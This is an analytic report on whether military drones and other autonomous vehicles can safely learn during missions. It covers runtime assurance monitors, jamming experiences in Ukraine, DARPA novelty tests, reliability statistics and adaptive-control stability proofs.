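A network's diagnosis of a fault cannot be measured directly, unlike speed or height. Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed "assurance monitors" to estimate whether such an output can be trusted. DARPA funded the work under its Assured Autonomy programme, which covered air, land and underwater vehicles.

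The monitors use conformal prediction, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, adapted to run in real time. Suppose engineers hold back 199 recordings of quadcopters with a weak front-left rotor and score how unusual each one looks. In flight, the network diagnoses a weak front-left rotor. If only three of the 199 recordings look at least as unusual as the new reading, then:

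score = (3 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 2 per cent

With a threshold of 5 per cent, the monitor rejects the diagnosis. Over many flights, this method rejects a correct diagnosis at most about 5 per cent of the time, but it is not guaranteed to catch wrong ones. The 5 per cent figure holds only if the new flights resemble the recordings. A new kind of damage breaks that assumption, although a very low score is at least a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

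In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) tested a monitor on an underwater vehicle with six thrusters. A network compared the commands to the thrusters with their measured speeds, then identified the weak thruster and roughly how much power it had lost. If the diagnosis passed the monitor's check, the vehicle shifted work to the other thrusters. The researchers ran more than 400 missions under various hazards and faults.

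All of those missions were simulated, and the researchers left tests on the real vehicle for later work. The network did not train during missions, so the trial tested a guard for a frozen network. The vehicle also had more thrusters than it needed, so it could compensate for the loss of any one, whereas a quadcopter has no spare rotors.

The wider DARPA programme did use physical vehicles. Space Daily's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small test aircraft that steered around an obstacle while taxiing and stopped when something obscured its camera. An underwater vehicle inspected seabed infrastructure without a map. The article gives no error rates. The programme's manager said the tools needed more work before real-world deployment.

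### Limits without a formula

The monitor in the underwater trial could check whether a diagnosis resembled earlier ones, but a barrier function needs a limit that engineers can write down. Only some limits on an armed vehicle are easy to express.

| Limit | What h could be | What the guard must know |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above 30 metres | Height minus 30 metres | Height above the ground |
| Tilt no more than 35 degrees | 35 degrees minus the tilt | Orientation |
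| Stay inside the permitted area | Distance to the edge minus stopping distance | Position, speed and braking |
| Keep enough power to land | Battery charge minus the charge needed to land | Charge, height and power use |
| Attack only lawful targets | No formula | Who or what the target is, and the circumstances |

During jamming, the guard can still use the quadcopter's gyroscopes to enforce the tilt limit. The permitted area is harder to enforce because the guard has to allow for error in the estimated position. If that error grows by 1 metre per second, it reaches 300 metres after five minutes. An aircraft estimated to be in the middle of a corridor 500 metres wide could by then be outside it, so the guard would have to order a landing well before the five minutes were up.

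No sensor measures whether a person is a fighter, is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight. Engineers could define h as a network's confidence that a target is military, minus 90 per cent, but the guard would then depend on a second network that is as hard to verify as the first.

Even an accurate network would make many mistakes if lawful targets were rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are military, and the network classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It would approve 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones as targets, so half of its approvals would be wrong. Whether a target is lawful also depends on context that a picture may not show.

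Engineers can still limit where and when a weapon may fire. A fixed limit could block attacks outside a marked area or within 500 metres of a listed hospital. This reduces the possible harm but doesn't determine whether anyone inside the area is a lawful target.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated driving. Platform-level protection was not enough to keep the mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty, since a car can drive to the wrong place without hitting anything. The paper proposes an additional monitor that checks commands against the mission. An experiment in which a pre-trained network issued the commands supported the same conclusion. Such a monitor works when the mission has explicit rules, such as which lanes are allowed, but it does not supply a rule for recognising a lawful target.

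### The cost of tight limits

Designers could protect the vehicle with damaged brakes by assuming the worst from the start and always intervening 90 metres before a boundary. But in a 100-metre yard, this would leave only 10 metres for driving at full speed, compared with 50 under the original rule. The learner would also get little practice at driving fast, which may be what it most needs to improve.

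A tight limit can even block the correction that would save the mission. If a crosswind accelerates the quadcopter sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it must tilt about 27 degrees to hold its line. A guard that allows only 20 degrees keeps the aircraft from tipping over but lets it drift away from home. No amount of learning can fix this, because the guard blocks any tilt above 20 degrees.

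The guard can also mislead the learner. Suppose the learner commands a steep turn, the guard replaces it with a gentle one, and the aircraft flies well. If the software records the steep turn as the cause, the learner will favour the command that the guard rejected. The software should record the command that the aircraft carried out and note that the guard intervened.

*From Biological Mechanisms to Task-Oriented Design Principles*, a review of fish-like underwater robots, recommends reporting how often a safety filter intervenes and how it behaves when it fails. Reporting both would be useful for military vehicles. The frequency matters because a filter that never intervenes during trials remains untested in practice, and one that intervenes every few seconds is doing much of the work of controlling the vehicle.

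Designers can reduce unnecessary interventions by making the safety limit depend on conditions. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adjusts the limit to the aircraft's main flight parameters, so that the system can intervene early in a fast, steep dive without interrupting ordinary low flying. This approach needs accurate readings, because intervening later leaves less room for error.

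### Letting the guard learn cautiously

Supporters reply that the guard can update its own model, as long as it does so more cautiously than the learner. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) treats adaptive barrier functions as one of the three main types. Designers could have the guard tighten a limit as soon as it finds evidence of damage and relax it only after an engineer has inspected the vehicle.

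For example, the vehicle could test its brakes for half a second while still 100 metres from the boundary. Undamaged brakes would slow it by 2.5 metres per second, and the damaged ones by 1.25. The guard would then lower its braking figure and move its intervention point from 50 metres to 90. If the vehicle first braked at 50 metres, it would detect the damage too late to stop before the boundary.

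The quadcopter is in a better position because its rotors are always working, so its software can detect a loss of thrust long before the aircraft needs full power. But a guard that reacts to every bad reading may treat a gust as a weak rotor and land a healthy aircraft. An enemy who discovered this could try to cause such readings.

A guard that updates itself is also learning in the field, so testers cannot treat it as fixed. But if it changes only one number, in one direction and within set limits, they can verify it much more easily than a network. In the braking example, they could test the guard at every braking value from 5 down to 2.5 metres per second squared and require the vehicle to stop immediately if it measured a lower value. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled CPS* describes a broader approach, in which software estimates risk during operation and checks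 whether the guarantees from the design stage still apply.

Supporters also suggest restricting learning to motion and navigation, where limits can be written as formulas and sensors quickly reveal mistakes. The quadcopter could adapt to its rotor and the wind while its image network stayed frozen until engineers updated it on the ground. On an armed vehicle, the software that identifies targets would also stay frozen, so it could not be updated to recognise a new kind of camouflage until after the mission.

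Even with this restriction, what the vehicle learns can still affect how well the frozen software works. If the quadcopter learns to save power by flying lower and tilting more, its camera will photograph trucks from angles that were rare in the image network's training. The network could then make more mistakes, even though its weights haven't changed and the quadcopter has stayed within every height and tilt limit.

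## How often does fixed behaviour meet situations it cannot handle?

Nobody publishes the share of missions that fail because the software had no suitable response. Armies and news organisations report how many drones a side lost or how many shells hit, but those totals combine the effects of jamming, pilot error, worn motors and bad luck. Partial evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where the enemy is real but records are patchy, and from a DARPA research programme that kept careful records of simulated surprises.

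### Three kinds of unforeseen situation

Designers list the conditions a vehicle may meet and test a range of values for each. The vehicle may still meet a listed condition at a new strength, as when a quadcopter tested in winds of up to 10 metres per second meets one of 15. It may also meet listed conditions in a new combination, like the chipped rotor, crosswind and jamming that the standard responses could not handle together. Or it may meet something that is not on the list. If the designers thought only of jammers that block signals, for example, the list would not include an enemy who poses as the quadcopter's operator and orders it to disconnect.

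New combinations of conditions are more common than one might expect. If a flight has 20 conditions and each is unusual on 5 per cent of flights, independently of the others, then 26 per cent of flights will have at least two unusual conditions. In war the share is probably higher, because smoke, jamming and gunfire tend to occur in the same places.

Supporters of fixed behaviour claim that it can handle familiar conditions at new strengths, and most new combinations of them, through feedback, replanning and networks that adapt with frozen weights. For a new kind of situation, a fixed system usually has only a fallback such as landing. Supporters of learning during the mission say that it can handle new kinds of situation too, if the effect shows up in the vehicle's motion. For example, a quadcopter can measure the downward pull of a net without identifying the net.

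People on the ground can add a missing entry to the list, so supporters of learning between missions have a good case for using it to handle new kinds of situations, though it doesn't help the first vehicle that meets one. Supporters of fixed safety limits claim only that a learner can guess wrongly about an unforeseen situation without crashing, as long as the situation hasn't also disabled the guard that enforces the limits.

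The boundaries between categories depend on how the designers wrote their list. For example, a jammer on a new frequency counts as a new strength if they listed jamming across the whole radio spectrum, but as a new kind if they listed only jamming of satellite signals.

### What jamming did to drones in Ukraine

In autumn 2026, a Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign Secret explained how his unit exploits drones' fallback behaviour, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. When jamming starts, some drones return to the last place they had a stable signal. His soldiers jam a drone until it turns back, stop until it comes forward again, and repeat this until it runs out of fuel. For a time they also posed as the drone's operator and sent it a command to reconnect. The drone then dropped its link, failed to make a new one and fell.

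This is the clearest report of drones failing because their behaviour was fixed. They did what their programmers intended, and the enemy could rely on it. Learning could fix this, but so could a new rule that stops the drone from turning back more than twice. Secret says his unit's ability to bring down a drone sometimes disappears overnight, and The Kyiv Independent explains that a method can stop working when Russian engineers change a drone's programming or hardware.

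Countermeasures against long-range drones take longer. In the Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, Defence Ministry researchers who dismantle wrecked Geran long-range attack drones estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop. Russia can modify the drones again after two or three months. Under the simplest delay formula for updates between missions, Ukraine's defences would always be out of date.

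Most of the changes the researchers found were to hardware. A Geran-3 that landed intact in 2025 carried a jet engine, a camera and a mesh modem, which is a radio that lets drones relay video and commands through one another. Jet-powered drones were attacking Kyiv daily by the summer of 2026. That autumn the researchers recovered a magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field and might keep a drone on course without satellite navigation. They had not yet established whether Russia would use it widely.

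Ukrainian military intelligence has also documented a Geran-4 variant that can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground with images loaded on board before launch. Its control logic does not need to change in flight.

The American Puma, a small unarmed reconnaissance drone that soldiers launch by hand, is closer to the scouting quadcopter. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine revives its grounded fleet of 500+ US-made Puma drones* reports that the United States delivered more than 500 in 2023 and that electronic warfare later grounded the whole fleet. A Ukrainian company fitted a new radio that lets operators choose a less jammed frequency band and raises the range from 16 kilometres to 50. Better flight software could not have achieved this, because the problem was the old radio.

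Soldiers do much of the adapting themselves. Digi24's *Nu putem lupta simetric cu Rusia* reports, in Romanian, a March 2026 interview with a commander in Ukraine's Typhoon drone unit. He says his people keep looking for frequencies the Russians aren't jamming and switch again as soon as the Russians find them. He aims to keep the success rate steady while Russia adds jammers, so the rate can stay the same through a long series of failures and repairs. An officer quoted in TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW* says every unit should have its own drone laboratory.

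The only figure for how often software changes is second-hand. Dagens' *Ukraine’s drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard* (2026) reports former CIA director David Petraeus as saying that Ukrainian software updates arrive in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks. None of these reports gives a comparable figure for Russian software. Dagens also cites a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research institute, that Russia has focused on mass-producing existing models instead of innovating quickly. That seems to conflict with the wreckage researchers' figure of two or three months. But those researchers attribute their difficulty mostly to Russia's larger scale, so Russia may be slower to invent changes but quicker to put the useful ones into thousands of drones.

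Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming because the pilot's commands and the video travel through a thin glass cable that unwinds as the drone flies. In Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, Yaroslav Filimonov, who heads a company that makes electronic warfare equipment, says these drones did not replace radio-controlled ones in 2025. They cost more, the spool adds weight, and the cable can snag and makes the drone harder to manoeuvre in cities. Filimonov has a commercial interest in radio control surviving, but these drawbacks follow from the cable itself. He adds that in 2025 nobody mass-produced drones that find and strike targets without an operator.

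Earlier in the war, hit rates varied with the pilot's experience. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through live video, were hitting 30 to 50 per cent of their targets. For new pilots the rate could be as low as 10 per cent. Jamming was the main problem. If new and experienced pilots had similar drones, much of the gap came from what the experienced ones had learned. The official predicted that hit rates would reach around 80 per cent with AI.

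In June 2024, Mint's *Drones in Ukraine get smarter to dodge Russia’s jamming signals* described a Ukrainian manufacturer that had replaced its attack drone's navigation equipment, antenna and video feed without changing the exterior. The article cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to Russian electronic warfare by spring 2023. This estimate can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of flights.

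### The Excalibur shell

Hit rates over time are available for one weapon, Excalibur, a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by satellite positioning. In 2014, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, estimated one version's reliability at 97 per cent. Reliability is the chance that the shell works as designed, so this figure does not measure how often it hits a target under jamming.

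According to Kyiv Post, the New York Times reported on nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian forces fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August. The Sun Journal's account of a confidential assessment gives a similar fall, from over 50 per cent to below 10, and attributes it to Russian jamming. The assessment warned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many of them landed unobserved.

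The missing observations probably don't change the conclusion. If observers saw only 50 of the August shells land and three of them hit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 per cent, still far below 55 per cent. The estimate could be further off if observers mostly watched the hardest shots. But Ukrainian crews had largely stopped using the shell even before American deliveries ended, as one would expect if it had stopped working.

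The speed of the decline is less certain. The blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (Isegoria, 2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, as telling Congress that the rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. The reports based on wartime assessments suggest a decline over months, and they are better evidence than a second-hand quotation. A six-month update cycle might have produced a fix before a seven-month decline ended, but not before a six-week one did.

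Satellite jamming was already known in 2022, but Excalibur shells met it at a new strength. Fixed methods need a usable measurement, and jamming removed it, although supporters claim these methods are good at handling stronger forms of familiar conditions. On-board learning would have had the same difficulty, with only a minute or two of flight to overcome it.

### Who did the learning?

| Problem | Reported response | Who learned | Could the vehicle have learned it alone? |
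|---|---|---|---|
| Jammers exploit a drone's programmed reactions | New programming or hardware | Engineers | Possibly, if it could recognise that it was circling |
| Jamming blocks satellite positioning | Stored images, and perhaps a magnetometer | Engineers | Not without the extra sensor or images |
| Jamming grounds the Puma | A new radio | Engineers, then operators choosing a band | Only the choice of band |
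| The enemy finds a unit's frequency | A new frequency | Radio operators | Possibly, within the range of its radio |
| Jamming cuts the pilot's link | Fibre-optic cable | Engineers | No |

None of these accounts describes a drone or munition that changed its own control logic in combat. This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because armies would have good reason to keep one secret. People working in laboratories, workshops and trenches found most of the reported solutions, many of which were components.

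Thousands of lost drones are weaker evidence for on-board learning than advocates often suggest, because those with the wrong radio would have been lost with learning software too. Frequency choice and the turn-back trap are better examples, because the drone could have detected both problems during the flight and had other actions available.

### Sharing combat data

Ukraine's largest organised effort to learn from the war takes place on the ground. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Ukraine was setting up the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. In March, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov offered allies access to battlefield data. He described continually updated datasets with millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat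 flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to the Avengers AI Labs platform under an agreement of 24 August 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors supply the platform's images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies can train models on 5 million frames, but the data must stay inside the Ukrainian system. A company can still take away the model it has trained.

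At 30 seconds a picture, one person would need about 20 working years to label 5 million frames. The platform also means that a Russian vehicle a British company has never seen in the field is no longer a new kind of situation by the time the company's drone leaves the factory. Whether a situation is unforeseen therefore depends partly on who has access to whose records.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. This is a large operational use of learning between missions, but the ministry owns the platform, and its figure doesn't show how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. The images mainly help with recognition, which doesn't enable a system to report targets when its radio is jammed.

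### Testing surprises in SAIL-ON

The war can't show how much learning would have helped, because nobody is known to have sent learning and non-learning versions of the same drone into the same jamming. DARPA ran comparisons of that kind in simulation from 2019 to 2023, under its programme Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, the programme's aim is AI that acts appropriately in novel situations, such as an adversary's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain.

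Researchers who design both a machine and its test can't easily surprise themselves. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, explain that DARPA therefore separated the ten teams building agents, the programs being tested, from the six teams inventing changes for the agents to face. Each agent first played under normal rules. At some point the evaluators changed the world without telling the agent, then measured whether it detected the change and how well it performed afterwards.

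A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent raised the alarm after the change and not before. To measure recovery, the evaluators compared the agent with a good baseline program that made no attempt to handle novelty:

reaction score = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

share of performance = agent after / (agent after + baseline after)

Suppose the baseline, a program that ignores the change, wins 75 per cent of games before the change and 20 per cent after it, while the agent wins 60 per cent after it. The reaction score, which measures how much performance survived, is then 0.8. The share, which measures how well the agent did compared with the baseline after the change, is 0.75.

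Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, entered an agent in a test that used the board game Monopoly. The agent played trials of 100 games against three baseline players. In one game of each trial, the evaluators changed something, such as the rents or the order of the properties, and kept the change for the rest of the trial.

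The agent looked one move ahead and added up four quantities for each possible move: its property, its expected rent over the next five turns, its expected rent over five trips round the board, and the gain from completing a colour group. Rents and dice odds were inputs to this sum, so the agent could adapt by replacing a number. It estimated the dice odds by combining its earlier belief with the rolls it had seen. If the earlier belief counts as 60 rolls with ten sixes, and 20 of 60 real rolls are sixes, the estimated chance of a six rises from 17 per cent to (10 + 20) / (60 + 60), or 25 per cent.

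The table gives the results for the changes that the evaluators rated hard.

| Change | Detected correctly | Agent's score | Best competitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Attributes, such as rents | 75% | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Positions and colour groups | 32% | 81.6 | 67.7 |
| New classes of object or action | 48% | 28.9 | 43.2 |

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call the scores win rates in their table but define them in the text as a ratio to the baseline's earlier wins. It is therefore safer to compare the two teams on the same change than to compare scores before and after it.

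These changes roughly match the three kinds of unforeseen situation. A higher rent is a familiar condition at a new strength, a rearranged board is a new combination of familiar conditions, and a new class of object is a new kind of condition. The agent did worst on hard changes of a new kind, where a competitor beat it. It correctly detected only a third of the board rearrangements but still did best on them, probably because it reread much of the board from the game and could play well without knowing that anything had changed.

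*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, closer to a military mission, that simulated an F-35 fighter and an autonomous surveillance drone. The drone observed the enemy at the start, and the fighter had to destroy a radar station while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. The agent had no advance information about what would change or in which battle.

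Before each battle, the agent used a written model of the world to plan the mission and predict how it would end. Afterwards it calculated:

inconsistency = sum over all aircraft of ‖observed final state − expected final state‖

If the result exceeded a threshold, the agent changed values in its model in fixed steps until the model's predictions came closer to what had happened. Suppose the model gives enemy missiles a range of 20 kilometres and one hits the F-35 at 26. The agent could try 22, 24 and 26, keep the value that best explains the loss, and use it to plan the next route. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) lists gravity among the assumptions in the same software's model of a game about throwing birds at pigs.

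The simulators' own planners failed completely when something changed, and Chao and colleagues report that their agent made better decisions. This is good evidence against planners that keep using an outdated model, but weaker evidence against fixed behaviour in general, because those planners, unlike a robust controller or a frozen adaptive network, were not built to tolerate surprises.

The agent could also change only the variables that people had put into its model. If the enemy introduced a laser and the model had no variable for lasers, the agent might increase the missiles' range in the model until its predictions fitted. That explanation would be wrong, but the aircraft might still stay far enough away. The agent repaired its model without engineers, but only after each battle, so the first F-35 to meet a change could be lost.

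*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, a 2023 paper on the programme's military tests, shows that the scoring also rewarded caution. An agent received 1 point for a win, 0 for a failure, and half a point for detecting a change accurately enough to justify aborting. An agent that won 40 per cent of its missions and failed the rest would average 0.4, less than the 0.5 earned by one that detected every change and aborted each time. Fixed software that reliably detected changes could therefore have scored fairly well without learning anything.

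Across the programme, Holder and colleagues found that some agents that never adapted coped well because their methods didn't depend on the details that had changed. How well agents reacted did not depend directly on how accurately they detected a change, and identifying the type of change helped little. Agents that acted in their world got feedback as they went, but those that only recognised images needed someone to supply labels, as with the truck by the bridge.

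Holder and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of repetitions. At 50 decisions a second, one million repetitions would take five and a half hours, but the quadcopter's battery lasts twenty minutes.

A later study, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), used small grid-like game worlds in which the rules change. A yellow key stops opening a door and a blue one starts to, or lava that used to end the game becomes safe to cross. The agent can discover the change only by experiencing it. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never find the shortcut across it, just as a drone that always flies around a jammer won't find out that the enemy has moved it.

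Newer tests on real machines, such as RAPTOR's quadcopters and the LINC boats, mostly changed how a vehicle moved and did not include an enemy inventing new tactics. In at least one simulated setting, the physical puzzles of *NovPhy* (2023), people still handled surprises better than AI agents did, according to Holder and colleagues. When the radio link works, asking an operator may therefore be the best response to a new kind of situation.

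### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a large set of records from failed missions, sorted by what would have prevented each failure. Reviewers would credit on-board learning only if the vehicle's sensors had detected the problem in time and it had a better action available. They would credit a faster update if another vehicle had already met the problem, and new hardware if the vehicle lacked a sensor, radio or motor it needed. Some failures would need two of these remedies, and a pilot's mistake might need none.

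The reviewers could check their judgements by rebuilding each mission in a simulator and flying it again with each remedy. Replaying the recorded sensor readings to a new controller would not be enough, because once the controller gave a different command, the vehicle would have gone somewhere else and every later reading would have changed. They should also fly each mission with a network that has a memory but whose weights are frozen. Otherwise they would credit learning with saving missions that fixed behaviour could also have saved.

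A sample of two hundred failures would be enough for a rough answer. If on-board learning would have prevented 10 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But the sample would have to include drones that never came back, or it would probably undercount the failures that jamming caused.

How often fixed behaviour meets situations it cannot handle could change how much risk is worth taking with learning. In the earlier fleet example, learning saved five missions in a hundred, which justified at most a 5 per cent chance of losing every aircraft. If the records showed that it would save only one, the acceptable chance would fall to 1 per cent.

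## Can a system that changes its own control logic be verified?

A commander who will accept a 1 per cent chance of losing the fleet needs evidence that the chance is that low. Testers usually provide it by flying many missions and counting the failures. Their results apply to the software version that flew, but a vehicle that learns keeps changing its software.

### How many clean sorties are enough

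Suppose the quadcopter fails on a fraction p of its sorties, independently each time. The chance of n clean sorties in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 sorties without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Claiming a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 sorties without a failure. If one sortie fails, the first claim takes about 4,700 sorties instead of 3,000.

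A hundred quadcopters with the same frozen software, each flying twice a day, complete 3,000 sorties in 15 days. If engineers release a new version every week and start counting again, each version gets 1,400 sorties, which, if completed without a failure, are enough to rule out failure rates above about 1 in 470. If an aircraft changes its own control logic after every sortie and the old results don't carry over, each version gets only one flight, which, if completed without a failure, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

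Separate learning also multiplies the verification work, because a hundred aircraft that have each learned on their own are a hundred versions to test. Even if they all stopped learning today, each would need 3,000 flights, which would take about four years at two a day. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that test results for self-driving cars support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that frequent updates may make the necessary testing infeasible.

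The formula also assumes that sorties are independent. If all the aircraft fly over the same bridge in the same weather, their results may be correlated. In the worst case, 3,000 sorties over 15 days amount to only 15 independent trials, enough to rule out only failure rates above 18 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a statistical method for test runs that may depend on one another.

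Simulation makes it practical to test a system over many sorties. A thousand simulators running at normal speed could fly 300,000 twenty-minute sorties in about four days. But the resulting bound on the failure rate covers only failures that the simulator can produce.

Testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates, even for software that never changes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

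The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, 98 per cent of inputs caused a failure after engineers removed the first fault, and 0.08 per cent did after they removed the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the program would still fail about every two minutes. On the same trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Each repaired program is a new version, so the calculation is relevant to a vehicle that improves in use. Butler and Finelli add that a failure rate that changes during the mission would require even more testing.

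Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a small, unarmed scouting quadcopter, which doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner. This limit is a stronger objection to learning in heavy or armed vehicles, where a single failure can kill people.

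### When old evidence still counts

The count of clean sorties need not restart if the quadcopter takes off with the same weights every time, adapts to the wind and its rotors in flight, and erases the changes after landing. Every sortie then tests the same combination of starting version and learning rule, so 3,000 clean sorties support the same claim as they would for frozen software. The drawback is that the quadcopter cannot use what it learned on one flight in the next.

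If the aircraft instead keeps what it learns for a week before returning to the starting version, each trial lasts a week. A hundred aircraft would take 30 weeks to complete the 3,000 trials needed to show that fewer than one week in 1,000 includes a failure. Testers can therefore gather statistics on a learning process, but each trial must last as long as the aircraft keeps what it learns.

When a change is permanent, engineers need an argument that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much such an argument is worth. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer. They assume that an assessor starts with three beliefs:

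- The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the winter failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
- She has the same confidence about the summer rate.
- She is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving.

Many sets of detailed beliefs fit these three statements. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, updates all of them on the evidence and uses the least favourable result. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84 per cent confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 90 per cent, the same increase that about 120 more clean summer scenarios would give.

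More winter driving would add little, because it cannot remove the assessor's 10 per cent doubt that summer is no worse. Much of the final confidence also comes from the 80 per cent she started with. The method makes this explicit, but someone still has to justify the starting figure.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left software updates to future work. Updates are harder to judge than changes of season, because weather records can show that summer has fewer wet roads, but no comparable record shows that a retrained network is no worse than its predecessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites earlier work on using safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterward, when engineers have reason to expect an improvement. It also cites a method that ties each stage of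 a gradual release to a conservative estimate of safety. That method would suit the five-aircraft trials that supporters of updates between missions propose.

Evidence carries over most easily for the parts that haven't changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests using the verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, as prior evidence about the whole vehicle. If the quadcopter's learner changes but its run-time monitor does not, proofs about the monitor's software remain valid. Past flight records of the two working together are less reliable as evidence, since a new learner may put the monitor in situations it has never faced.

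### What a stability proof shows

A mathematical proof can cover versions of the control logic that nobody has flown. The best-developed proofs are for adaptive control, in which software adjusts a few numbers in a controller during use.

Let x be the speed at which the quadcopter is tipping, in degrees per second. Damage makes the aircraft amplify its own rotation by an unknown constant a, and the flight computer applies a correction u:

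rate of change of x = a × x + u

The computer sets u = −θ × x, where θ is an adjustable gain, and raises the gain for as long as the aircraft keeps rotating:

rate of change of θ = γ × x²

Here γ sets how fast the computer learns. If engineers knew a, they could choose the gain θ* = a + 1 and the rotation would die away. They don't know it, so the proof combines the rotation and the error in the gain into one quantity:

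V = x² + (θ − θ*)² / γ

Substituting the two rules into the rate of change of V gives:

rate of change of V = 2x × (a − θ) × x + 2 × (θ − θ*) × x² = −2x²

The unknown a has cancelled out. Since −2x² is never positive, V cannot grow, so neither the rotation nor the gain can grow without limit, however severe the damage. V also cannot fall below zero, so the rotation must eventually decay to zero. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function.

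*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how designers came to base adaptation rules on Lyapunov functions after an earlier approach failed. That approach, the "MIT rule" of 1958, moved a setting in whichever direction reduced the error. It could make a system unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and changing the setting. Researchers built the Lyapunov-based rules between 1965 and 1985.

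The proof doesn't require the computer to learn the correct gain. The rotation can stop while θ is still wrong, and from then on the aircraft provides no more information. Accurate learning needs varied commands, which for the quadcopter might mean wobbling on purpose, and a commander may not want that while the aircraft is photographing a bridge.

Every step also depends on the equations, which assume that damage stays constant, that the gyroscopes are exact, and that the motors respond at once with unlimited power. In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with such proofs might not withstand small disturbances or behaviour missing from the model. The result became known as Rohrs's counterexample.

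The quadcopter's equations show how this can happen. Suppose an undamaged aircraft (a = 0) has γ set to 1 and a starting gain of 5, and sensor noise keeps the average value of x² at 0.01. The gain can only rise, because x² is never negative, and it climbs by 0.01 per second on average. If the motors respond a tenth of a second late, the aircraft becomes unstable once the gain exceeds π/2 divided by the delay, or 15.7. It reaches that point after about 18 minutes of apparently normal flight. Each correction then arrives too late, so the aircraft swings harder, and the larger swings raise the gain faster.

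Slower learning would delay the failure but weaken the protection against damage. Because V never grows, x² can never exceed the starting value of x² + (θ − θ*)² / γ. If the starting gain is wrong by 5 and γ is 1, the upper bound on the aircraft's rotation rate before it recovers is just over 5 degrees per second. Raising γ to 25 lowers that bound to about 1 degree per second, but noise then drives the gain to its limit in 43 seconds instead of 18 minutes.

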